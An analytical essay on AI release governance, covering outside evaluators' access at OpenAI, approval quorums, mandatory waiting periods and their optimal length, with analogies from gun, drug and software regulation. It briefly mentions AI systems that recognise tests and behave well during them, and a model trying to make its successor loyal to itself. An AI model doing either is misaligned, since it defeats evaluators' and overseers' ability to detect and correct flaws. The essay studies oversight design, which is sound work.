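Most of the criticism concerned the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would presumably discourage employees from reporting anything awkward.

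In October, METR wrote that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already publicly promised the access.

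OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who has seen one company's methods could carry them to her next client. thezvi also concedes that OpenAI took these steps voluntarily and chose credible partners for useful work.

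His sharper objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that task first. An assessor can do excellent research on one training run without learning, for example, whether a team skipped a required review. Someone voting on a release would need that information at least as much as the research.

By December, Nightingale's researchers thought the access limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. This was a prediction, since the pilot had months left to run. An inconclusive advisory report doesn't delay deployment, but under an approval quorum an inconclusive result counts as no approval, which gives the developer a reason to grant the missing access.

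### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

None of the published or reported terms gives an assessor a vote or a veto. Amodei's original proposal didn't either, since it had assessors check, report and help to assess, but not approve. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for settling disputes about the assessments, such as a refusal to share a document, but these don't let an assessor stop a launch. Transluce may come closest to release decisions in its follow-up work, when it is due to learn how test results inform them, but it would not take part in making them.

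An evaluator could stop a release indirectly, by finding something alarming enough to make the company abandon it. In *k*-of-*n* terms, however, none of the four has a vote. If more assessors were added on the same terms, the company would still need no outside approval.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it doesn't fill the gap. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but no court can enforce it.

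An auditor typically examines whether a company's controls worked, often long after the decisions they were meant to control. A board committee can act before a release, but someone designing a strict quorum would count it as an insider. A company could strengthen both checks without waiting for a law by writing into its own rules that no release goes ahead without the auditor's approval.

Amodei has since argued that legislation should require embedded evaluators and independently audited risk reports. thezvi supports both but doubts that tests and audits will be binding unless someone works out how to enforce them. A vote on releases would be one way to do so, and would be fairly simple to draft.

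### What makes a refusal stick

An outside vote adds little protection if the company can choose a voter who never refuses. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. In a hypothetical pool, testing organisations pass 20% of unsafe systems on average, but the two most lenient each pass 35%. If the company picks those two and needs only one of them to agree, an unsafe system that insiders support passes 58% of the time (1 − 0.65²), compared with 36% for two average organisations. A company could choose lenient testers without bad intentions, because people who raise few objections are pleasant to work with. Someone else should therefore appoint the outsiders for fixed terms, and the company should be able to object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

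Money can sway even carefully chosen approvers. A testing organisation that earns most of its income from one developer will worry about losing the next contract if it refuses a release. Paying the same fee whatever the verdict helps with the current case but doesn't remove the pressure to win a renewal. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund that a separate body distributes. Approvers may also be tempted by much larger sums, such as an offer to buy their company. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Approvers should lose their seats as soon as they enter talks with the developer about a sale or a job. OpenAI's procedures for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

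Outsiders also need enough time to do the work themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. An approver in that position should refuse, or say nothing, until she has had time to check.

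Technical competence includes knowing which test to ask for. In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid medicine, mainly for children with sore throats, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody tested whether it was poisonous until patients had died. An outside laboratory then found a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died in all. An outside reviewer who had only confirmed the company's results would have missed the poison.

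Few organisations can do better than that for frontier models. METR alone took part in the summer trial, the Hugging Face investigation and the November programme. If every developer relies on the same two or three groups, a blind spot at one affects the whole industry, and a busy month could leave several companies waiting for the same people. Paying to train more evaluators may improve a quorum more than any change to its threshold.

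Confidentiality restricts someone who votes less than someone who can only publish. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what the engineer said about the monitor, but an approver could act on it without publishing it, by withholding approval until she had seen the logs. A vote is therefore easier to reconcile with trade secrets than a right to publish everything. But the public then has to take the decision largely on trust. A reasonable compromise is to publish every vote, with a short reason and a note of any material the approver asked for and didn't get.

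None of these measures will help if people who speak up lose their jobs. OpenAI said it dismissed Balesni and his two colleagues for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Whether or not the company was right, thezvi argues, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the industry before any licensing system begins.

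Approvers who work for the company also need protection. If the head of safety withdraws her approval during the waiting period and the chief executive can replace her the next day, her withdrawal achieves very little. The rule could cancel all pending approvals whenever an approver leaves or loses her post, so that removing her would delay deployment longer than answering her objection.

Legal liability should not bias an outsider's vote in either direction. If victims can sue her for approving a dangerous model but nobody can sue her for refusing a safe one, she has a strong incentive to refuse. Letting the developer sue her for revenue lost during a delay would push her toward approval instead, and a small nonprofit might not survive even a lawsuit it won. The contract should protect her from liability for an honest vote either way, but not for fraud, leaking secrets, or signing a report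 she never read.

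## How long the wait should be and what it should block

In the launch example, the testing team finished its rerun on the sixth day of a 14-day wait. If the rerun had taken three weeks, the model would have gone out a week before anyone knew the result, so the 14-day wait worked partly by luck. A designer who wants to do better has to choose a length and decide what starts the clock, what the company can't do during the wait, and what happens if the model changes before the wait ends.

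### Time to test and time to object

Approvers need time before they vote, or they will have no test results to vote on. They also need time between the last vote and the release, in case an approval turns out to be a mistake or a forgery.

A release schedule can easily leave enough time for testing but hardly any for objections. According to miclchen, METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. If approvers had voted that day, a 14-day wait after the vote would have moved the release from 7 August to 15 August.

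Testing takes longer when the model is unfamiliar. According to AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that miclchen quotes, substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days. The objection period can be much shorter, because an approver only has to read a notice to spot a vote she never cast. A few working days might be enough for most of the year, though perhaps not in the last week of December, when approvers may be away.

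A company can't save time by overlapping the testing and objection periods, because approvers need the full test results before they vote, and people need time between the vote and the launch to notice a forged vote. Four weeks of testing and two weeks for objections therefore take six weeks. The company can shorten this a little by sending approvers the results as they arrive, so that they have read most of the evidence before they vote and need less time afterward to reconsider.

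### The waits proposed in 2026

Most of the waits that people proposed in 2026 are meant to keep a company from using its newest model to build the next one, even if staff may already use that model for other work. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the gains to improve itself further.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the estimate.

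Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Safety and alignment work is exempt, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also makes a speed limit on self-improvement one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. According to Diario TI, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would again be exempt, and smaller companies would not have to comply.

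Anthropic's own 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everybody. He admits this and describes Anthropic's wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his defence that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He also said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

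AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes much further. It tentatively proposes barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after the model finishes training.

| Rule or proposal | Length | What has to wait | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial (CNA, Diario TI) | 14 days from the end of training | Use of the new model in research on more capable models | Safety and alignment work |
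| Amodei's proposed law (Diario TI) | 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency extends it | Use of a much more capable model to advance the next ones | Safety work |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Perhaps 9 months from the end of training | Any use of the model in AI research | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | No fixed length | The move from research to internal use, and from there to external use | None named |
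| EU code of practice (miclchen) | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Nothing, since this is guidance on testing time | Does not apply |

The first three lengths have very different effects when models arrive quickly. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait lets its researchers use the newest model for 46 of those days. A 60-day wait keeps them always one model behind, a 90-day wait one or two behind, and a nine-month wait four or five behind. The 60-day interval is hypothetical, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, just 48 days apart.

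A fixed wait also slows a fast developer proportionally more than a slow one. If each model takes six months to build and needs the previous model's help throughout, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time between models. If AI becomes so good at research that building a successor takes one month, the same wait adds 47%, and a 60-day wait triples the time. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because the rule has the largest effect where progress is fastest and therefore most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may also accept the rule more readily, since they would expect it to change little.

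### A date or a condition

Anyone can check whether a fixed wait, such as 14 days, has passed. A wait can instead end when the developer meets a condition, however long that takes. In OpenAI's stage reviews, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are good enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. Similarly, Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, have improved.

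When someone has found a specific fault, a condition for resuming works better than a fixed wait. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model until it has a good remedy. A 14-day time-lock would let the company resume on day 15 with the problem unsolved. Some of Amodei's critics object to his plan on similar grounds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI that people can't control, not merely delay it, so a time-lock of any length would not satisfy him.

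The drawback of a condition is that somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it. The AI Futures Project would ideally let outside assessors estimate each company's risk and have the government set a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. At present, it's hard to see how anyone could measure that risk to within a factor of ten. The group admits that the method needs competent assessors, that companies would press them to find less risk, and that a government could use such a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. A fixed wait leaves much less room for such pressure and abuse.

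An approval quorum can combine a condition with a fixed wait. The *k* approvals are already a condition, because an approver can refuse until she has seen the evidence she wants. The time-lock then only has to protect against the approvers all being too confident too soon, which their own judgement can't do. A fixed number of days is best for this, because a wait that the approvers could end whenever they felt ready wouldn't protect against their overconfidence.

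Besides the 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety measures had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no figures.

### What starts the clock

Anthropic's waiting period starts at the end of training, but the developer has a good deal of freedom to decide when that is. After the long first round of training, a company usually fine-tunes a model and puts it through reinforcement learning, sometimes for months. It could declare training finished when the last large run stopped and spend the 14-day wait on tests it had planned anyway, in which case the wait would have no effect. The wait could also end before anyone outside the company knew that the model existed.

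The clock could instead start when the developer files the model's hash with an outside auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different code. The hash gives the auditor a dated record without revealing the weights. If the auditor can later calculate the hash of the model in use, a match shows that the model has not changed since the filing.

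A hash gives testers no evidence, though, so the testing period should start when they have working access and the documents they need. If a company sends an invitation on the first day of a 28-day period and the passwords on the tenth, the testers have lost about a third of their time. The objection period should start later still, once the last required approval is on record and all the approvers have received notice of it.

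### What the company can't do while it waits

Public release is the simplest stage to block because outsiders can see whether a company has complied. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment are delayed too. It cites Anthropic, which by then had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months, and US export controls that delayed the deployment of Claude Fable.

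The danger is that a company can keep using a model during the wait, when nobody else has it. If the model helps build its successor in those months, the company already has the next generation by the time the public learns what this one can do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that even a model in storage is a risk, because someone might steal the weights.

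A wait can help prevent theft of a model's weights only if it comes before training, since the weights exist from the day training ends. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, and Diario TI reports that the company has created tightly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. A designer mainly worried about theft should therefore put the wait before the training run and make it depend on finishing this kind of security work.

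Under the AI Futures Project's lag, customers would probably get a model months before its developer could use it for AI research. This would reverse the usual order and give governments and everyone else time to see what the model can do. But an outside firm could still use the public model to generate training data and sell the data to the developer. To prevent this, developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data, which the group already recommends for the same reason in another of its proposals, a minimum share of computing power for outside customers.

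A company can also save up work during the wait. Its researchers could spend Anthropic's 14-day wait designing a hundred experiments for the new model and start them all on day 15. This hardly matters if the purpose is to find faults before the model influences its successor, because the safety teams still get their 14 days. But if the purpose is to slow the industry down, the wait delays progress by less than 14 days.

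The company in the launch example could set a separate wait before each step that could cause a different kind of harm. It might wait a few days before staff use the model on internal systems, and longer before they use it for research on its successor. The waits could overlap where the same tests are relevant to both steps.

### When the model changes during the wait

Suppose that on day 12 of a 14-day wait, a tester finds that the model gives dangerous instructions if asked in Welsh. Engineers retrain it slightly and the fault disappears. If any change restarts the clock, the earliest release date is day 26. If changes never restart it, the company ships the retrained model after testers have had it for two days.

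Restarting the 14-day wait after every repair gives a company a reason to call a fault minor and leave it alone. If the wait never restarts, a company could submit a weak early checkpoint and swap in a much stronger one on day 13. The second problem is worse because it would make the wait meaningless, so a full restart should be the normal rule.

The approvers can allow exceptions if they settle them beforehand. Companies often convert a model's weights to a less precise number format to reduce running costs. This changes the hash but usually has little effect on behaviour, so repeating the main tests might be enough. A narrow safety repair could have a shorter wait of, say, five days. Classifying a repair as narrow should require as many approvals as the release itself, so that the engineer who wrote the repair can't shorten the time-lock alone.

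Further training should also restart any wait before a model is allowed to help with capability research. Otherwise a developer could take a nine-month-old model, train it for another month on the newest methods, and still count it as nine months old.

### What to exempt

Testing has to be exempt, because nobody can find a model's flaws during the wait without running it. It's harder to decide how much other safety work to allow. Suppose Anthropic's alignment researchers use a new model in its first 14 days to write thousands of difficult problems that reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Those problems might also be excellent training material for a more capable successor.

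Anthropic decides for itself where this line falls. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge it, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't report that anyone checked the 14 days, recorded which jobs used the new model or published the record. Keeping such a record should take little work. An embedded evaluator could then pick 50 jobs at random and ask what each one was for.

The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety with capabilities and that a regulator will know too little to separate them. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or if companies exploited them. It also suggests allowing safety research only on computing power whose results and code the company publishes, with limited exceptions. A company that used the exemption for capability research would then pay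 the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

A company won't put its best production code into research that rivals can read, so published research may be less relevant to the models that matter. For this reason the group would start with a small share of computing power, such as 5%, and raise it only if the work produced more safety than capability. A designer could adapt the idea to a wait by exempting tests and monitoring from the start, and other safety research only if the company publishes it. A short wait hardly needs such detailed rules, but during a nine-month wait it would be a serious loss if safety researchers couldn't use the models they most need to understand.

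### A simple model of the best length

A short calculation shows what the length of a testing period should depend on. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and releasing it with the flaw would cause harm *H*. While the company waits, testers find the flaw at a rate *r* per day, and each day of delay costs *c*. After *t* days the expected total cost is

*p* × *H* × e^(−*rt*) + *c* × *t*

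The left-hand part is the expected harm from a flaw that nobody has found yet, and the right-hand part is the cost of the delay. Another day of waiting reduces the expected harm by *p* × *H* × *r* × e^(−*rt*), and it is worth it as long as this exceeds *c*. Setting the two equal gives the best wait:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*pHr*/*c*)

If *pHr* is less than *c*, the formula gives a negative number and the best wait is zero, because even the first day of searching isn't worth what it costs.

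If *p* = 5%, *H* = 1,000, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the flaw would do as much harm as 1,000 days of delay. These numbers are illustrative, like the error rates used earlier. The first day of testing then prevents about 5 units of expected harm, while the delay causes 1. The best wait is 10 × ln 5, or about 16 days. If there is a flaw, the testers have an 80% chance of finding it by then, so the chance of an undiscovered flaw falls from 5% to 1%. The total expected harm, including delay, is about 26 units, compared with 50 for an immediate release.

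If the testers find flaws at a rate of only 0.02 per day, the first day of testing saves 1 unit and costs 1, and each later day saves less. The best wait is then zero because the testing is too slow to justify a delay, even though the flaw is just as likely and just as harmful as before.

| Rate of finding the flaw, per day | Best wait if *H* = 1,000 | Best wait if *H* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 days | 115 days |
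| 0.05 | 18 days | 64 days |
| 0.1 | 16 days | 39 days |
| 0.3 | 9 days | 17 days |

The right-hand column shows that a slow search doesn't always mean the wait should be short. When the harm is large enough, even slow progress justifies waiting, and the best wait becomes longer. But whatever the search rate, the best wait is never longer than *pH*/(e*c*), which is about 18 days in the left-hand column. For 90 days to be the best wait when *p* is 5%, *H* has to be at least 4,900, and for nine months it has to be about 15,000. Some people would think both figures reasonable for a model that might contribute to a catastrophe. Amodei and the AI Futures Project also want their waits to slow self-improvement, a benefit the formula leaves out.

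If nobody looks for flaws during the wait, the search rate is zero, and 14 days of waiting cost 14 units while leaving the chance of a flaw at 5%. If the company instead doubles its testers' rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the best wait falls to 11.5 days and the expected cost falls from 26 to 16.5. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to the cost of nearly ten days of delay for the extra testers.

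So it matters what a company does with the time. By Amodei's account in The Straits Times, the delay to Anthropic's next training run helped the company move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, but it suggests that people were looking. Scripps News also quotes Amodei calling the setbacks to his company's launches "costly delays", so *c* was not zero either.

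The same formula gives a shorter period for objections. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone forged an approval, that the resulting release would cause harm of 10,000, and that notified approvers would discover the forgery at a rate of 0.5 per day. The best wait is then a little over three days.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it assumes that testers find every flaw at the same rate, but they will probably find the easy ones first. Some flaws may also be undetectable with their tests, for instance because the AI system recognises a test and behaves well. If a fifth of flaws are like this, the best wait in the first example falls from 16 days to 14, and the chance of an undiscovered flaw when it ends rises from 1% to 2%. A different test might find those flaws, but waiting longer with the same tests wouldn't.

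The model also assumes that a flaw does no harm until the wait ends, which is true only if the wait blocks every use in which the flaw could do harm. If staff are already running the AI system on the company's own systems, some of the harm may come on the first day. The model further assumes that finding a flaw takes no resources and always prevents the harm, although in practice an approver may hear about a flaw and accept it. The daily cost can also change during the wait, for instance if a rival releases something better.

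Finally, the formula assumes that testers search at a fixed rate, but that rate may depend on the deadline. A team that has 16 days might put the work off and do all of it in the last three. The company would still wait 16 days, but the chance of an undiscovered flaw would be 3.7%, not 1%.

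## Whether a mandatory wait improves decisions

The formula for the best wait assumes that testers use each day to look for flaws. A wait can also help in ways the formula leaves out, or pass without anyone doing anything useful. Researchers have studied compulsory delays for gun buyers and players of bargaining games, deadlines at drug regulators, and freezes on new code at software companies. None of these settings closely resembles a committee deciding on an AI system, so whether the findings apply depends on why the timing made a difference in each case.

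In the launch example, a 14-day wait could have prevented a bad release in three ways. The chief executive approved the launch on a Thursday evening, a week after a rival's release, and might have felt less sure by the following Tuesday. The testing team had time to finish its rerun, which gave the head of safety new evidence. Everyone who knew about the launch also had time to object, including any approver whose vote someone had forged.

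A single wait can make judgement less impulsive, allow time to gather more information and give others more time to object, so the three effects are easy to confuse. But they call for different designs. A weekend may be enough for someone to calm down, while a wait meant to allow for a three-week test has to last at least three weeks. And people can't object to a release they haven't heard about, however long the company waits.

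### Handgun waiting periods

Some US states make people wait, typically for two to seven days, before they can collect a handgun they have bought, in the hope that anger or a suicidal impulse will pass. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed elsewhere. They estimated that a wait reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun apparently didn't turn to other weapons.

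States choose their own gun laws, so another change in those states could explain the result. For a stronger test, Luca and colleagues used the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a new five-day wait on 19 states for some or all of February 1994 to November 1998. The estimate was again 17%.

The Brady wait was meant to give local police time to check the buyer's background. Some states used an instant check instead, which let the researchers estimate the effects of the wait and the check separately. The wait reduced gun homicides, and the check made no significant difference. This suggests that the wait worked by giving buyers time to cool off, although police with five days may also find records that an instant check misses.

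Luca and colleagues' main estimates showed 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but when they allowed each state its own long-term trend and controlled for other conditions, the reduction shrank to about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* also casts doubt on the 17% reduction in gun homicides. It estimates gun homicides at 0.99 times their expected rate from the fifth year after a state adopts a waiting period, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17% reduction would be 0.83, below that interval.

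A true reduction of between 5% and 13% would fit both homicide estimates, since Luca and colleagues' margin of error runs from about 5% to about 28%. The estimates also measure slightly different things, because the Brady waits were in force for less than five years. Reviewers disagree about which deaths a wait prevents. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises research suggesting that waits may reduce gun suicides, with only limited evidence for homicides, which is almost the reverse of what Luca and colleagues found.

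Even if the 17% estimate for gun waiting periods is right, little of the effect carries over to an approval quorum. An angry person buying a gun acts alone and may be calm within days. Five approvers reading a long technical report are rarely angry, and a company's financial interest in a launch doesn't fade in a few days. A cooling-off period is more relevant to the chief executive, who may be reacting to a rival's announcement when deciding to ask for approval.

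### Bargaining after a pause

Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of cooling off because researchers control what people learn during the delay. Two such experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers out of anger, even though accepting would earn them something.

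Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the game with 168 students at Maastricht University and €10 to divide. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. The others first filled in a questionnaire, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a version online with 1,250 participants. Their responders decided at once and then, 24 hours later, got an unexpected chance to change their minds. Some participants played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of €500, a cheap way to imitate high stakes.

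| Experiment | Offer out of 10 | Acceptance at once | Acceptance after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | 1 | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | 2 | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, cash | 2 | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, lottery | 2 | 72.3% | 79.5% |

Surprisingly, the ten-minute delay had a much larger effect than the one-day delay, partly because the two groups started from different acceptance rates. Without a delay, only 16% of the Maastricht students accepted an offer of 2, compared with 57% of the internet participants who played for cash. After the delay, the two groups' rates were much closer. The Maastricht percentages are also based on few people, because each condition had only 42 responders and not all of them received a low offer.

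The timing of the first decision probably matters as well. The Maastricht students who waited did so before answering, whereas the internet participants had already said yes or no and had to reverse themselves to change their decision. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to do this, in which case their results would underestimate the effect of cooling off. An approval rule can put its wait before or after the vote, and this comparison suggests that waiting before the vote does more to change people's minds, though the experiments differed in several other ways.

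Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when the stakes are high, but their evidence is fairly weak. In the lottery group, 11 people switched from rejecting the unfair offer to accepting it, and three switched the other way. This difference is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. In the cash group, nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting.

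The experiments show that a pause can change a decision without new evidence. Most of the lottery players who switched to accepting explained that two tickets were better than none, which they could have worked out the day before. Only one of the responders who changed their minds had talked to anyone about the game. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite other bargaining experiments in which people under time pressure accepted fewer unfair offers, which fits this pattern.

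However, in these games cooling off made people more willing to say yes. That helps if the goal is to earn money, but an approver's job is different. Suppose she refuses a release on Monday because the company sent her half of the test records and ignored two of her emails. By Friday she may be less annoyed and inclined to approve, though the records are still missing. If she had written down her reasons on Monday, she could check on Friday whether the company had addressed them.

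### What deadlines do to drug approvals

Studies of deadlines are relevant to time-locks because they show what happens when experts have to finish reviewing a product by a certain date. However, a time-lock sets the minimum time a decision can take, not the maximum.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined this question at the FDA, the US drug regulator. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the agency's decisions cluster just before its review deadlines. Drugs approved in that period later had more safety problems, such as severe warnings and market withdrawals.

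Hurried reviews could explain why drugs approved right before the deadline caused more trouble, but these may also have been difficult drugs that would have caused more trouble whenever the agency approved them. If so, giving reviewers more time would help less than the comparison suggests.

Studying informal deadlines avoids part of this problem. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals in the data came in December, more than twice the 8.5% that an even spread would give. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that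 regulators had rushed most.

There is no obvious reason for a difficult drug to reach its final decision just before a holiday, so the surge is harder to explain by difficulty alone. But nobody assigned drugs to December at random, and the drugs approved then could differ in some way the researchers didn't measure.

This evidence is the most relevant to an AI release. The reviewers were experts judging technical evidence about a product whose maker wanted to sell it, and they had no reason to be angry. They probably lacked the time to go through the evidence properly. Approvers who receive a model's test results two days before a vote have the same problem.

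The drug studies therefore support giving approvers enough time before they vote. They don't directly support a compulsory wait afterwards, because the researchers compared approvals near a deadline with other approvals and did not compare regulators with and without a minimum wait.

### How a wait can move the rush

Suppose a company has announced a launch for 15 December and its rule requires a 14-day wait after the last approval. The approvers then have to vote by 1 December, so the pressure to say yes is greatest at the end of November instead of in mid-December. The drug studies suggest how this earlier deadline may affect decisions made just before it.

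The company can avoid this by setting the launch date only after the last approval. This makes it harder for the marketing department to book venues and brief journalists, but it leaves approvers with no launch date to rush to meet. If a company has to announce a date early, it could at least start the mandatory wait only after each approver has had the full results for a set number of days.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators put some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before the final go-ahead. An AI company could do the same with any model that got its last approval close to a deadline, using a reviewer who hadn't voted the first time. This would give the wait after the vote a definite purpose. The idea is still a proposal, and a second reviewer who is just as busy might do no better than the first.

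Without a task of that kind, a wait can easily become a formality. An approver who has said yes may consider the matter closed, and nothing in the rule makes her look again. In the internet bargaining experiment, 135 people first accepted the unfair offer, and only nine of them rejected it a day later. Some never returned to the page, and the researchers counted them as having kept their decision. The participants had learned nothing new, and accepting was the profitable choice, so the low number isn't surprising. But an approver who hears nothing new during a 14-day wait has similarly little reason to reconsider.

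A developer that automates its tests, so that they take an hour instead of three weeks, might also conclude that it no longer needs to wait, although an approver would still need a few days to notice a forged vote. Many states likewise abandoned their waiting periods when a national instant check replaced the Brady wait in 1998, because the police no longer needed the five days. If Luca and colleagues are right about cooling off, those states lost a benefit that the Brady wait hadn't been designed to provide.

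### Time for others to object

None of these studies isolates the value of giving other people time to object. The players in the bargaining games decided alone. The Brady wait comes closest, since the police could stop a sale, but they were carrying out a check that the law required. The five days were useful to them only because they had been told about the sale.

The argument for an objection period therefore relies mostly on reasoning. It is fairly strong for forged votes, which are easy to spot, and weaker for disputed test results. In a dispute, extra time also helps people who want the release to go ahead. In Schikora's bribery experiment, a minute of messages was often enough to win over an official who had voted honestly. If an approver withdraws on day six, the company has eight more days to persuade her to approve again. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring her to record what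 new evidence changed her mind.

### Delaying only the risky changes

Software companies have long used a form of delay called a code freeze, in which engineers can't release any changes during a busy period such as the holiday shopping season. A freeze is mainly meant to protect customers from new faults when those faults would do the most harm, not to improve anyone's judgement. It holds back safe changes along with dangerous ones.

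*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon Prime Video, reports that only about 5% of code changes there have caused incidents. Meta said in 2025 that it had replaced major code freezes with an AI model that predicts how likely each change is to cause a serious fault. Engineers can release low-risk changes but must hold the others. During one partner event in 2024, they released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

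This is a strong case for selective delay, although the evidence comes from the company that built the tool. Meta's account doesn't define "minimal" or compare the event with a similar one under a freeze. Meta's researchers were more cautious in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), warning that they had judged their models on a single measure, the share of serious incidents caught. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes another move away from freezes, which had lowered risk but slowed engineers down. The paper doesn't name the company, so this may not be an independent example.

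*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example setting in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 changes and, as at Prime Video, 50 of them are faulty. The score holds back 100 changes, including 30 of the faulty ones. Of the 900 released, 20 are faulty, or about 2.2% instead of 5%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a website, because engineers can undo most faults within hours.

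It would work very badly for publishing a model's weights, since 40% of the dangerous releases would skip the wait and nobody could recall them. An AI developer would also struggle to build a comparable score. Meta can learn from a long record of code changes and the incidents they caused, but an AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year and may never find out which of its refusals to release were correct.

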